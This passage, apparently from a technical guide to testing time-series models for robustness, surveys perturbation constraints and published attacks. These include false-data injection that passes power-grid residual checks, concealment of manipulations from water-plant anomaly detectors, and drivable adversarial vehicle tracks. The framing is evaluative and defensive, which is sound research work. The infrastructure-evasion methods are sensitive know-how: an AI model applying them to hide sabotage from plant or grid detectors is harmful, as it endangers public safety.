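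In a different test, three cardiologists diagnosed 48 shuffled traces, 12 original and 36 altered, and gave every altered trace the same diagnosis as its original. The altered traces included those from the L2 search, so the result doesn't favor smoothness over L2. The cardiologists noticed some of the changes but attributed them to instrument noise, so the traces were plausible to them but not imperceptible. Chen and colleagues suggest that the diagnoses stayed the same because doctors rely on the intervals between peaks, while most of the changes were in the troughs.

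The smoothness score does not limit straight ramps. Chen and colleagues write that a score of zero means the perturbation is a constant shift, but a straight ramp also scores zero because all its differences are equal. Such a ramp can defeat the bearing alarm from the first section. The original readings, (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7), gave an alarm score of 1.0 and triggered the alarm. Subtracting the ramp (0, 0.07, 0.14, 0.21, 0.28) leaves (0.10, 0.13, 0.26, 0.39, 0.42), which lowers the alarm's score to −0.12 and keeps it silent. The altered readings look like a bearing that is warming more slowly.

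A smoothness limit therefore needs a separate cap on size. It also excludes some real faults, such as a loose connector that makes a reading jump and then jump back.

### Frequency bands

Any series of readings can be rewritten as a sum of waves of different frequencies, using a calculation called the Fourier transform. A spectral limit allows a perturbation to contain only some of those frequencies:

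$$\delta = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(M \cdot \mathcal{F}(\delta)\big)$$

$\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, and the mask $M$ is 1 at permitted frequencies and 0 at all others. The attack either removes the forbidden frequencies after each step or penalizes them during the search.

This type of limit makes most sense when it matches a filter in the equipment. Chen and colleagues used it for a second attack, in which the attacker injects interference while the monitor is recording. Their mask removed frequencies below 0.05 Hz, where slow drift lies, and the mains hum frequencies of 50 and 60 Hz. They also applied EOT over random time shifts, since the attacker wouldn't know when a recording had started.

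They prepared each perturbation on one recording and tried it on 100 others of the same class, with 200 random shifts. Between 97% and 100% of attempts succeeded, depending on the pair of classes, and a more realistic filter made almost no difference. Shorter perturbations usually worked less often. The team had no equipment for a physical test, and success in software is weak evidence that the attack would work physically, since the similar heartbeat attack by Ono's group lost most of its effect in hardware. They also set a minimum size for the perturbation during the search to help it work on unfamiliar recordings, so the high success rates don't show that a faint perturbation would work.

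Limiting smoothness also loosely limits frequency, because taking differences between neighboring readings shrinks slow waves far more than fast ones. At 300 readings a second, the rate Chen's team used, a 1 Hz wave can be about 48 times as tall as a 50 Hz wave and receive the same smoothness score. A search that minimizes this score will therefore tend to produce slow changes.

Slow changes to a signal can be the most damaging. In experiments on public recordings of heartbeats and epileptic seizures, changes between 0 and 5 Hz reduced the accuracy of neural networks more steeply than higher-frequency changes did. Protecting the band from 5 to 20 Hz, which contains much of the sharp central spike of a heartbeat, made the heart models considerably more robust, but the brain-signal models remained very sensitive to slow waves even under strict spectral limits. Testers therefore shouldn't assume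 that a smooth perturbation is harmless.

A filter in the device may not help much with this. The one in Ono's heart monitor removes everything below 0.5 Hz, but it still passes nine-tenths of the band from 0 to 5 Hz. Removing more would damage the signal, because the slower parts of a heartbeat are in the same band.

A drawback of spectral limits is that they spread a perturbation out in time. A perturbation confined to frequencies below 5 Hz needs roughly a tenth of a second to build up, so it can't reproduce a sudden jump from a loose electrode. It also starts before the moment the attacker is targeting and continues after it, so an attacker reacting to a heartbeat in real time would have to begin before the heartbeat arrived. Applying a frequency mask to a whole stored window hides this difficulty.

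### Summary statistics

A different approach is to keep some overall properties of the series close to their original values and leave the individual readings free. Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, call their version TSA-STAT. For each chosen statistic $S_i$, the altered series must satisfy

$$|S_i(x_{\text{adv}}) - S_i(x)| \le \varepsilon_i$$

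When there are several sensors, the limit applies to each channel separately. The argument for this is that engineers often describe time series by their statistics, and classifiers built on these statistics can work well.

Belkhouja and Doppa began with nine candidate statistics, including the median and the autocorrelation, which measures how strongly each reading resembles earlier ones. They kept the mean, the standard deviation, the root mean square, and either skewness (how lopsided the values are) or kurtosis (how extreme the outliers are). They chose these by checking which statistics the search could bring close to their original values on part of one dataset of phone-accelerometer recordings. This test favors statistics that are easy to match, but one that is hard to match might be better at excluding implausible series.

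The root mean square adds almost nothing to the set, because its square equals the square of the mean plus the square of the standard deviation. More seriously, none of the remaining statistics depends on the order of the readings, because autocorrelation was the only candidate that did.

Reversing the bearing's readings to (0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1) leaves all of these statistics unchanged. But the readings now show the bearing cooling instead of overheating, so the alarm's score drops from 1.0 to −2.8. A heart trace with its readings shuffled at random would also stay within limits on these statistics. Yet tight limits would exclude a steady offset from a badly calibrated sensor, one of the most common errors, because it shifts the mean.

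The attack also changes the form of the perturbation. Instead of adding a fixed $\delta$, it passes the series through a polynomial:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = a_0 + a_1 x + a_2 x^2$$

The calculation uses separate coefficients for each reading. Setting $a_1 = 1$ and $a_2 = 0$ gives an ordinary additive perturbation. With $a_1 = 1.1$ and the other coefficients at 0, a reading of 2 rises by 0.2 and a reading of 10 rises by 1, so the size of the change depends on the reading. Belkhouja and Doppa used polynomials of degree 1 or 2 because degrees of 3 and above barely made the attack more effective.

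They prove that polynomials allow more adversarial examples than additive perturbations do, but the proof compares them with a $\delta$ that doesn't depend on the series. For a single known series, polynomials have no advantage, because any altered version is the original plus some $\delta$. The polynomial is useful when an attacker prepares one set of coefficients in advance and applies it to many series, since each series then receives a different change. That attacker resembles the one in the previous section who has no time to compute anything on live data.

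In most settings, at least 70% of TSA-STAT's examples produced the label the attacker wanted, though results were weaker on two of the nine datasets. When examples made against a convolutional network were tested on an LSTM, a network that processes readings in sequence, between 37% and 89% produced the chosen label on eight datasets, but only 5.7% did on recordings of pen strokes.

There is much less evidence that these altered series resemble the originals. Belkhouja and Doppa plotted original and altered series on a two-dimensional map that places similar items close together, and the TSA-STAT examples were usually at least as close to their originals as the PGD examples were, but no human readers compared the series. The search also only penalizes changes to the statistics, so a tester who wants a firm limit has to check each finished series against it. The same paper derives certificates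 for these statistics, which also ignore the order of the values.

### Stretching time

All the limits so far compare each reading with the one at the same position in the original. If a heartbeat arrives slightly late, this comparison produces two large errors, one where the beat should have been and one where it is. CySER's *Security of Time Series Machine Learning* (2025), a set of workshop slides from Washington State University, describes TSA-STAT as too complex for some such changes and then presents a measure that accounts for time shifts, scaling and frequency changes.

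The measure is dynamic time warping (DTW), the distance behind the nearest-neighbor classifier in the first section. It lets one reading match several neighbors in the other series, provided the matching never goes backwards. For two series $x$ and $z$, it fills in a table of running costs:

$$D(i,j) = |x_i - z_j| + \min\big(D(i-1,j-1),\ D(i,j-1),\ D(i-1,j)\big)$$

Each entry is the mismatch between reading $i$ and reading $j$, plus the smallest total mismatch along any path leading to that entry. The DTW distance is the entry in the last row and column.

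If the pulse (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) arrives one reading late, it becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). The two signals differ by 1 at two readings, so the L2 distance between them is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The rows below are the original readings and the columns are the late ones.

| | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
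| **0** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **0** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The bottom right entry is 0, so the DTW distance between the two pulses is zero. The path with the lowest total matches the second reading of the original with two zeros in the copy, then pulse with pulse, and finally the last two zeros of the original with the final zero of the copy.

This is reasonable if the task is to recognize the shape of a pulse, but in a control task the timing may matter most. Suppose a switch in a tank gives one reading per minute, and a 1 stops the pump. With the late copy, the pump runs for an extra minute and the tank may overflow. In a window of 600 readings, the pulse could arrive nine hours late and the DTW distance would still be zero, as long as at least one zero follows the pulse, so a DTW budget of any size would allow the delay.

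Timing can also decide the correct label in classification. The regular beats in (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) have a DTW distance of zero from (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), in which the third beat comes early. Real heartbeats have more complicated shapes, so the distance wouldn't be exactly zero. But an early beat defines some of the abnormal classes in Ono's experiment, and the cardiologists in the ECGadv study appear to have relied on the intervals between beats, so a classifier that changes its answer when a beat comes early may be correct.

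A tester can fix this by limiting the stretching as well as the distance. Reading $i$ may match reading $j$ only when $|i-j| \le w$, where $w$ is the longest delay the task can tolerate. The distance between the two pulses in the table is 2 with $w = 0$ and zero again with $w = 1$. An attacker who alters live data can usually delay a reading but can't deliver one before it exists, so a test against such an attacker should also allow matches in only one direction.

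*Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain* (Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa, 2022) presents an attack based on dynamic time warping (DTW) distance. The direct method, gradient descent on a differentiable approximation of DTW, is slow. Chen's team measured about 12 seconds per step on a heart recording, compared with 0.05 seconds for either the L2 norm or their smoothness score.

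The attack avoids computing the DTW distance at every step by choosing a random alignment before the search and keeping it fixed. It then adds up the differences between matched readings along that alignment. The DTW distance is the smallest such total over all possible alignments, so if this total is within the limit, the DTW distance is too. The computation for each step grows in proportion to the length of the series instead of its square. A new random alignment gives a different adversarial example, and when the team generated several for one series, at least 87% differed from all the others by more than the chosen threshold.

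A second term in the search rewards a large L2 distance from the original, which pushes the attack toward examples that L2 methods would miss. Belkhouja and colleagues also avoided extreme stretching in the random alignments, after finding that it produced series that no longer resembled the original. Their restriction is a practical form of the limit $w$, though they chose it based on how the series looked rather than on the harm that a delay might cause.

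With full access to the model, the attack produced every target label for every input on the main test datasets, which included heart, motion and epilepsy recordings. It also fooled most of the networks that the team had trained to resist FGSM, PGD and similar attacks, but that training was never meant to cover the changes this attack makes. For the same numerical budget, the DTW set contains the whole L2 set and more, and the attack is designed to search the part outside the L2 set.

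It is unclear whether those changes look natural. Chen and colleagues cite two studies in which DTW-like measures matched people's rankings of curve similarity better than L2 distance did. But when they tried the differentiable version of DTW in their own attack, the example they show had suspicious spikes and looked worse than the one from the search that combined smoothness and L2. Belkhouja's team showed that series from the same class cluster more tightly under DTW. This supports using DTW to sort unaltered series, but an attack searches for unusual ones, and the team didn't ask people to judge the results.

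### Choosing the limit from measured noise

To test the model against ordinary disturbances, the tester can base the limit on the sensor's own errors. The tester records the sensor during normal operation and subtracts the best available estimate of the true value, which might come from a more accurate instrument or a simple model of the process. The difference is called the residual. Subtracting a smoothed copy of the recording is easier, but it removes slow drift from the residual, so the resulting limit would exclude the changes that were most damaging in the experiments on heart and brain signals.

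The tester then cuts the residuals into windows as long as the model's input and calculates the chosen measures for each window. These might be the largest single error, the L2 norm, the largest jump between neighboring samples and the power in each frequency band. A limit at the 99th percentile of a measure admits 99% of normal windows. When several limits apply together, more than 1% of normal windows may break at least one, so the tester should check the combined rate and loosen the limits if it is too high.

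Estimating a 99th percentile reasonably well requires several hundred separate windows. Collecting 500 windows of 600 readings each takes three and a half days at one reading per second, or about seven months at one reading per minute. Overlapping windows increase the count without adding much information, because they share most of their readings.

Real noise is also rarely independent from one reading to the next. If a thermometer is slightly high now, it will probably be slightly high a second later. A limit can include this by using the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the errors at each pair of positions vary together:

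$$\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta \le c$$

Suppose two neighboring readings each have noise of 0.1 degrees, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. The formula gives about 1.05 for raising both readings by 0.1 degrees and 20 for raising one and lowering the other by the same amount. The two perturbations have the same norm, but the second gets a higher value because this noise is much less likely to produce it. In effect, the formula sets smoothness and frequency limits from the data, so the tester doesn't have to guess them.

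For 600 readings, the matrix has 180,300 distinct entries, too many to estimate from a few hundred windows. Assuming the correlation depends only on the time between two readings reduces the number to 600. The formula describes typical noise better than rare jumps, so a separate cap on each reading is still worthwhile. If a disturbance moves several channels at once, the matrix has to cover them together.

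Before running an attack, the tester should add the recorded residuals to correctly classified inputs. If this ordinary noise already changes the predicted labels, a search for the worst case is unnecessary. The tester should also round every altered reading to the sensor's resolution, keep it within the sensor's range, and then confirm that the attack still works.

The limit can also be too large. On one set of motion recordings, Belkhouja and Doppa found that a standard image attack often changed at least one reading by 1.5 or more, while many pairs of recordings from different activities never differed by that much at any point. A limit of that size can therefore allow changes that turn a recording of one activity into a genuine recording of another. A model robust to every change within the limit would have to give both recordings the same label, so some answers counted as failures would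 be correct. Comparing the limit with the distance from each recording to its nearest neighbor in another class reveals the problem before testing.

Noise measured in normal operation is a poor guide to how much a failing sensor or an attacker can change a signal. A cracked thermocouple can drift far beyond the 99th percentile of that noise, so the tester needs recordings of such faults, or at least a realistic model of them, to set a separate limit. An attacker can use any change that the installation's checks let through. If the software monitoring the bearing rejects only changes faster than half a degree a minute, that rate is the attacker's limit, even if the thermometer's noise is a tenth of that.

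## Keeping several sensors consistent with one another

Many models take input from dozens of sensors at once. A tester can limit the change to each signal, as in the previous section, and still produce a set of readings that no real plant could generate, because the measured quantities depend on one another. To prevent this, the tester needs limits that apply to several readings together.

### A tank with three meters

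Suppose a water tank has a floor area of one square meter, so every 10 liters raises the level by 1 cm. One meter measures the inflow, another measures the outflow, and a gauge measures the level. Over a period $\Delta t$, a computer can check whether the three agree by calculating

$$r = A\,\Delta h - (q_{\text{in}} - q_{\text{out}})\,\Delta t$$

Here $A$ is the floor area, $\Delta h$ is the rise in level, and $q_{\text{in}}$ and $q_{\text{out}}$ are the inflow and outflow. The residual $r$ is the volume of water unaccounted for in the readings.

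Water enters a tank at 50 liters a minute and leaves at 30, so the level rises by 20 cm in ten minutes. An attacker wants to hide the rise until the tank overflows.

| What the attacker alters | Inflow (liters/min) | Outflow (liters/min) | Rise in ten minutes | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 30 | 20 cm | 0 |
| Level only | 50 | 30 | 0 cm | −200 liters |
| Level and outflow | 50 | 50 | 0 cm | 0 |
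| Level and inflow | 30 | 30 | 0 cm | 0 |

A steady level and an outflow of 30 liters a minute are each normal for this tank, but they can't both be true when the inflow is 50 liters a minute, because 200 liters would be unaccounted for after ten minutes. An attacker who controls a flow meter as well as the level sensor can make the readings balance again, for example by reporting an outflow of 50. The consistency check doesn't detect these changes, even though they are large (the false outflow is two-thirds higher than the true one). A second meter further down the outlet pipe would expose the false outflow, unless the attacker controls that one too.

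Real meters have errors, so the check needs a tolerance. If each flow meter may be off by 1 liter a minute, the residual can reach 20 liters in ten minutes of normal operation. An attacker who controls only the level gauge can use that tolerance to hide a rise of 2 cm every ten minutes, or 12 cm an hour. Running the check over an hour helps if the errors in each ten-minute period are independent, because they partly cancel. A tolerance of about 49 liters would then be enough, and the attacker could hide less than 5 cm an hour. The longer check doesn't help if a meter always reads 1 liter a minute too high, because its errors accumulate along with the attacker's.

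### Undetectable changes in a power grid

Grid operators run a larger version of this check. They estimate the state of the grid from its meter readings and treat a poor fit as a sign of bad data. In 2009, Liu, Ning and Reiter showed that some false readings pass the check however large they are, a result that Li, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *ConAML*, summarize and build on. The linear model of the grid is

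$$z = Hx + e$$

The vector $z$ contains the meter readings, $x$ is the state (the voltage angle at each node of the grid), and $e$ is noise. The matrix $H$ comes from the layout and electrical properties of the grid. The operator chooses the state that fits the readings best in the least-squares sense, then calculates the residual:

$$\hat{x} = (H^{\top}H)^{-1}H^{\top}z, \qquad r = z - H\hat{x}$$

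If $r$ is longer than some threshold, the software reports bad data. Now suppose an attacker picks any vector $c$ and adds $a = Hc$ to the readings. The new estimate is

$$(H^{\top}H)^{-1}H^{\top}(z + Hc) = \hat{x} + c$$

and the new residual is

$$z + Hc - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x} = r$$

The estimated state has moved by $c$, but the residual is unchanged. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because the attacked readings fit the model as well as the original ones did.

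Li and colleagues illustrate such constraints with a junction where meter 1 measures the total current and meters 2 and 3 measure its two branches. Suppose the readings are 50, 30 and 20 amperes. If an attacker raises only meter 2, to 36, the best fit becomes 52, 34 and 18, and the residual has a length of about 3.5. If the attacker instead raises meters 1 and 2 by 6 each, the readings become 56, 36 and 20. The branches still sum to the total, so the residual is zero.

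The result assumes that the attacker knows $H$ and can simultaneously write exact values to every meter that $a$ changes. If a line has gone out of service since the attacker copied the grid's layout, the attacker's $H$ is out of date and part of the change shows up in the residual. That part grows with the size of the attack. The linear model is also an approximation, so a large shift that balances in it may not balance in a full alternating-current model.

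A meter that the attacker cannot alter restricts the choice of $c$. If $H_P$ contains the rows of $H$ for the protected meters, the attacker needs

$$H_P\,c = 0$$

If the operator protects only meter 1 at the junction, the attacker can still raise meter 2 by 6 and lower meter 3 by 6 without being detected. If the operator protects meters 1 and 2, the attacker can't make any undetectable change, because those two readings determine the current in both branches. In general, the operator has to protect at least as many meters as there are unknowns in the state, and choose them so that their readings alone determine it. Li's group states that an attacker can always find a valid change "in practical scenarios", but this is true only where the protected readings don't fully determine the state.

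The same algebra shows how many meters are always enough for an attack. Li and colleagues simulated a standard test grid with 39 nodes and a meter on each of its 46 branches. One node is the reference, which leaves 38 unknown angles and 46 − 38 = 8 independent equations between the readings. An attacker who controls any nine or more of the meters can therefore always find an undetectable change.

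### Searching within known equations

Engineers have responded to this weakness by training neural networks to detect false readings that pass the residual check. ConAML attacks these networks by searching for a further change to the false readings that satisfies the grid's equations and makes the network label the readings as normal.

One way to make a search satisfy an equation is to project each step onto the changes the equation allows. In the junction example, suppose the gradient of the attacker's objective for meters 1, 2 and 3 is (−2, 1, 0), so lowering meter 1 or raising meter 2 would help the attacker. Projection removes the part of the step that breaks the balance, which leaves (−1, 0, −1). This works well when the equations are linear, but when they aren't, finding the nearest valid point can be slow, and there may be more than one.

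A penalty instead lowers the attacker's score for every violation. This is easy to program for any equation, but the search nearly always ends with a small violation. If each ampere of imbalance gains the attacker 1 point and the penalty is $\lambda$ times the square of the imbalance, the search settles on an imbalance of $1/(2\lambda)$ amperes, which is never zero. The tester therefore has to check the finished readings for violations separately.

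The search can also generate only valid readings. It varies meters 2 and 3 freely and computes meter 1 as their sum, so no violation can occur. ConAML takes this approach, but with a shortcut: it keeps the gradient values for the free readings and ignores the value for the computed one. In the example, the shortcut gives a step of (1, 1, 0), which balances but moves the attacker's objective the wrong way, because the harm from raising meter 1 outweighs the gain from raising meter 2. Including meter 1's effect gives (−3, −1, −2), which balances and helps. A failed search with this shortcut is therefore even weaker evidence of robustness than usual. (The team rejected PGD on the grounds that neural networks aren't convex. The projection step depends only on the constraints, however, and here those are linear.)

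When the constraints are inequalities, ConAML steps freely until the readings violate one, then goes back and treats that inequality as an equation for one step. ConAML applies this method to the flow meters of SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant in Singapore used as a research testbed. One constraint there is that the flow at a later meter cannot exceed the flow at an earlier one.

The most restricted attacker in these experiments could read and alter only the compromised meters and had no access to the defender's network. The attacker trained a substitute network and searched for a change that worked across many recorded values of the unseen readings, much as expectation over transformation does with room echoes. The defender's grid network, which had been 98.3% accurate, detected only 14%, 4% and 28% of the altered false readings when the attacker controlled 10, 13 and 15 meters.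 In the water plant, where accuracy had been 97.2%, the network detected between 1% and 2.3%. Each attack took less than half a second to compute, which is shorter than the two to four seconds between samples in a typical power grid control system.

The water result is weaker than it looks because Li's group made its "anomalies" by adding random noise to normal readings. The network therefore learned to recognize noise, which is easier to disguise than a real attack on a pump or valve. Attackers who could see every reading but still had to use a substitute network usually did worse than those who saw only the compromised meters. With seven water meters, the defender caught 89% of the attempts by attackers who saw every reading. This is probably because their search stopped as soon as it fooled the substitute on one exact set of readings, and readings that fool one network this narrowly often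 fail to fool another.

### Rules and correlations learned from normal data

Few plants have a complete set of equations, so many detectors learn from recordings of normal operation how the readings usually vary together. Erba, Taormina and colleagues attacked one such detector in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2019). It was based on an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input. The autoencoder reproduces normal readings accurately but unusual combinations badly, so the detector raises an alarm when the average error is large.

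The experiments used two water-distribution systems, a simulated one with 43 sensors (the BATADAL dataset) and a physical testbed, WADI, with data from 82 sensors. In both, someone had already manipulated the process, and the task was to hide the effects from a detector by falsifying sensor readings. Without concealment, recall (the share of time steps during a manipulation at which the detector raised an alarm) was 0.60 on the simulated system and 0.68 on WADI.

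Three attacks were compared. A replay attack sends normal readings recorded at the same time on an earlier day. A white-box attack finds the reading with the largest reconstruction error, tries other values from that sensor's normal range, keeps the one that reduces the average error most, and repeats until the error falls below the detector's threshold. A black-box attack, which requires no knowledge of the detector's parameters, trains a separate autoencoder on normal data and passes the readings through it to bring them closer to normal combinations.

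| WADI sensors the attacker can alter | Recall after replay | After white-box attack | After black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 82 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| 70 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| 30 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Those on one controller | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

Replaying normal readings from every sensor can hide an attack because those readings are consistent with one another. Replaying only 30 of WADI's 82 sensors makes the attack easier to detect than replaying none, because the normal readings conflict with those from the other 52, which still reflect the attack. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay raises more alarms unless the attacker controls at least 95% of the readings. This is roughly right for most of the simulated cases, where recall rose to 0.94 with 25 of the 43 sensors replayed and came down only when the attacker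 controlled 40, but it is too strong as a general rule. On WADI, replay lowered recall with 70 sensors (85%) and also with ten or fewer. In the simulated system, replaying the sensors attached to a single controller lowered recall from 0.60 to 0.36.

The white-box attack cut recall from 0.68 to 0.12 by altering only 4 of WADI's 82 sensors. These were the sensors that an unrestricted attack had changed most often, chosen separately for each manipulation, so this is the best case for the attacker. It is more realistic to limit the attacker to the sensors on one controller, and that attack did equally well. A black-box attacker who could neither read nor alter anything beyond that controller still reduced recall to 0.45. In a live trial on the testbed, concealment reduced the number of manipulations detected from four of five to none, although that attacker could alter every sensor.

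Readings that satisfy a learned detector may still break the laws of physics. The white-box attack kept each value within its normal range and otherwise measured consistency only by the detector's own error, so it had no reason to preserve a water balance that the detector had learned poorly. Li's group ran the black-box method on their simulated grid and found that over 90% of its examples violated the grid's equations. They fooled the neural network every time, but the ordinary residual check would have rejected most of them. (Li's group was promoting a rival method, and Erba's had designed theirs for water systems.)

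Learned correlations can also be too strict. If two pumps have always run together because of the operators' schedule, a detector may treat one running alone as impossible. A tester who uses the same correlations to decide which states are plausible will then leave out a state that is physically possible.

Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2018), in *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, studied a detector that predicts each important reading from the others. It raises an alarm if

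$$|y_s - f_s(y_{-s})| > \tau_s$$

where $y_s$ is the reading of sensor $s$, $f_s(y_{-s})$ is the prediction from the other readings, and $\tau_s$ is the threshold. The attacker wants to push one critical reading as low or as high as possible without triggering any alarm, while altering no more than a fixed number of sensors.

This check limits the attacker less than it seems to. In the experiments on a simulated chemical plant, five critical sensors had detectors, but the 36 sensors used for the predictions had none. Changing an unguarded reading shifts both the prediction and the range of acceptable values around it. If a linear model gives a temperature reading a weight of 0.5, raising that reading by 4 units lets the attacker raise the critical reading by an extra 2.

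Ghafouri's team attacked linear predictors by solving an optimization problem that also chooses which sensors to alter. For neural networks, they used a linear approximation to take a small step, tested the result on the actual network, and halved the step if the result triggered an alarm. The neural networks predicted normal readings more accurately than the linear models, but the attacker could often push the critical reading considerably further against them. The comparison covers only small networks on one simulated plant, so it doesn't establish that linear models are safer in general.

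Some plants also check sensor and actuator values against explicit rules. Engineers at SWaT wrote 23, one of which requires the inlet valve to be open 12 seconds after the tank level drops to 500 mm or below. *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2021) found that existing attacks on neural detectors had limited success when a rule checker was also running. The paper's attack used gradients to alter the sensor and actuator values. It then used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies the best candidates, to find valve and pump states that passed the rules. The attacker knew everything about the neural network, but knew only whether the rule checker accepted each attempt, not how it worked.

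On SWaT and WADI, this lowered the detectors' accuracy by roughly half on average, with the altered data still satisfying the rules. This figure isn't comparable with Erba's recall, because accuracy counts false alarms as well as missed attacks. Jia and colleagues also recalculated the correct label for every altered series, because changing some actuators can change what the plant is doing.

Rules like these describe how the controllers should behave, which is only part of what is physically possible. For example, a jammed inlet valve is an ordinary fault that breaks the 500 mm rule. A tester interested in faults shouldn't use such rules to exclude inputs.

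### Vehicles and the laws of motion

A self-driving car tracks the positions of nearby vehicles and predicts where they will go. An attacker can drive one of those vehicles along a path chosen to make the prediction wrong. The vehicle's position, speed, acceleration and direction are linked, because each follows from how the others change over time.

Small changes in position can imply impossible accelerations. With positions $p$ recorded every $\Delta t$ seconds, the estimated acceleration is

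$$a_t = \frac{p_{t+1} - 2p_t + p_{t-1}}{\Delta t^2}$$

When positions are recorded twice a second, moving the middle of three successive points by half a meter changes the acceleration calculated from them by 4 m/s², which is equivalent to hard braking. Moving the three points by +1, −1 and +1 meters changes it by 16 m/s², more than any ordinary car can manage.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, kept each perturbed position within one meter of the original. They also required speed, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration to stay within three standard deviations of the dataset's average. If a perturbation broke a limit, they scaled the whole perturbation down until it met every limit. Across three models and three datasets, the attack increased the prediction error by about 150%, and 62% of attacks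 moved the average prediction by more than half a lane.

Scaling down a perturbation can bring it within a limit on acceleration, because a smaller change in position causes a smaller change in acceleration. This doesn't work when the sensor readings must satisfy an equation. If raising one meter's reading means the currents at a junction no longer balance, raising it by half as much still leaves them unbalanced, and they balance again only when the change is removed entirely.

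Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *AdvDO*, found that limits taken from data can be too loose. The largest acceleration in one of the datasets was over 20 m/s², about twice what a top sports car can reach, because estimating acceleration from sparse positions exaggerates small tracking errors. Their own search varies the acceleration and the curvature of the path, which a simple model of a steered vehicle converts into positions. The search sets hard bounds on these controls and penalizes collisions and large departures from the original track.

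They compared the attacks on AgentFormer, a prediction model that also uses a road map:

| Attack | Average error (meters) | Tracks breaking the vehicle's limits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.83 | 0% |
| Zhang and colleagues' search | 2.34 | 10% |
| The same search with realistic limits | 1.88 | 0% |
| Cao and colleagues, final state fixed | 2.23 | 0% |
| Cao and colleagues, starting state fixed | 3.39 | 0% |

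Realistic limits removed nine-tenths of the older attack's effect, but the new search found drivable paths that did far more damage. A tester who used only the older attack would therefore have wrongly concluded that the model was nearly robust to such paths. The older attack probably failed because a violation at any point on a track shrinks the perturbation along the whole track. Cao's group also gave it only 30 search steps, whereas Zhang's had allowed up to 100, so the comparison may understate the older attack's strength.

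The figure of 3.39 also needs care because only the starting state was fixed. The altered track can therefore end at a different position or speed, and the last observed position strongly influences any forecast. The version that kept the final state unchanged is a stricter test of the model, and it increased the error by 22% instead of 85%.

Later papers have tightened the constraints. *SA-Attack* (2024) uses a model in which curvature changes continuously, which rules out the instant switch from full left to full right that a limit on curvature alone would allow. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025) also constrains what the vehicle does after the prediction. For example, an altered track may drift towards the next lane and lead the model to predict a lane change. If the test assumes that the car then continues straight along its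 recorded path, the car may need an impossible swerve to get back to it, but if the car changes lanes, the prediction was correct.

### What the constraints remove and what they leave

Physical constraints eliminate most of the changes that an unrestricted search would use. In the simulated grid, an attacker with 10 meters must satisfy up to eight equations, which may leave only two independent ways to alter the readings. In the water plant, the false data that Li's most restricted attacker could inject were about a tenth the size of those in an unconstrained attack. But in the grid, the injected data ranged from about half the unconstrained size to slightly more than it.

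Requiring sensor readings to satisfy physical equations leaves fewer possible perturbations, but it also makes the remaining ones harder to detect. A simple check can find a perturbation that breaks the water balance, but not one that satisfies every equation. Detecting the latter takes information outside the attacker's reach, such as a protected meter or a physical relation that the attacker doesn't know about.

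Before searching for perturbations that satisfy the constraints, the tester should check the constraints against recorded normal data. If many normal readings violate them, the equations may be missing something, such as a bypass pipe or a leak.

Whether a test should require sensor readings to be consistent depends on what causes the perturbation. If someone opens a valve or swerves a car, the real quantities obey physics and accurate sensors report them, so the test should exclude inconsistent readings. An attacker who falsifies readings on the network only has to pass the installation's own checks. Readings from a broken sensor need not be consistent with anything. If a flow meter sticks at 50 liters a minute, the readings no longer balance, even though the actual water does, and a test restricted to balanced readings would leave out one of the most common faults in the plant.

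## Running the test on the whole pipeline and across overlapping windows

The limits described so far apply to raw sensor readings, but a model seldom receives them in that form. Software cuts the readings into windows, rescales each window, fills any gaps and repeats this when the next reading arrives. A tester who skips these steps can alter numbers that exist only inside the software, or give the same reading two different values in overlapping windows.

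Fink and colleagues measured how much such mistakes matter for the CERN crystal-alignment network by leaving steps out of the test and comparing the results. The 2026 NASA Formal Methods Symposium accepted their study, according to RWTH Aachen's *Paper at NFM 2026*.

### Two channels that share some of their noise

During an alignment scan, a motorized mount slowly turns the crystal while two detectors measure stray particles. One detector is beside the crystal, and the other is at the absorber, a block further along the beam that catches the particles the crystal deflects. At the right angle, the crystal's atomic planes trap particles and steer them into the absorber, so the signal beside the crystal dips and the signal at the absorber peaks.

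CERN's *Machine Learning model classifying crystal channeling in operation in CCC*, which describes an earlier version of the network, adds that the signals have one reading per second. The software uses the crystal's bending angle and the size of each rotation step to set the window length.

The network gives each window one of three labels. "Channeling" means that the window contains the right angle, and "no channeling" means that it doesn't. "Partial well" means that a different set of atomic planes has trapped some of the particles, which produces a shallower dip. In the scan that CERN shows, the network reports a partial well and, right afterwards, channeling with a probability above 90%. These two labels can therefore appear next to each other in an ordinary scan, and a small disturbance might plausibly turn one into the other.

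Fink and colleagues identified two sources of noise. The readout electronics disturb each detector separately, while fluctuations in the beam disturb both at once. With their main settings, the perturbation of channel $c$ at time $t$ is

$$\delta_{t,c} = \sigma_c\,\big(0.10\,u_t + 0.02\,w_{t,c}\big), \qquad |u_t|\le 1,\quad |w_{t,c}|\le 1$$

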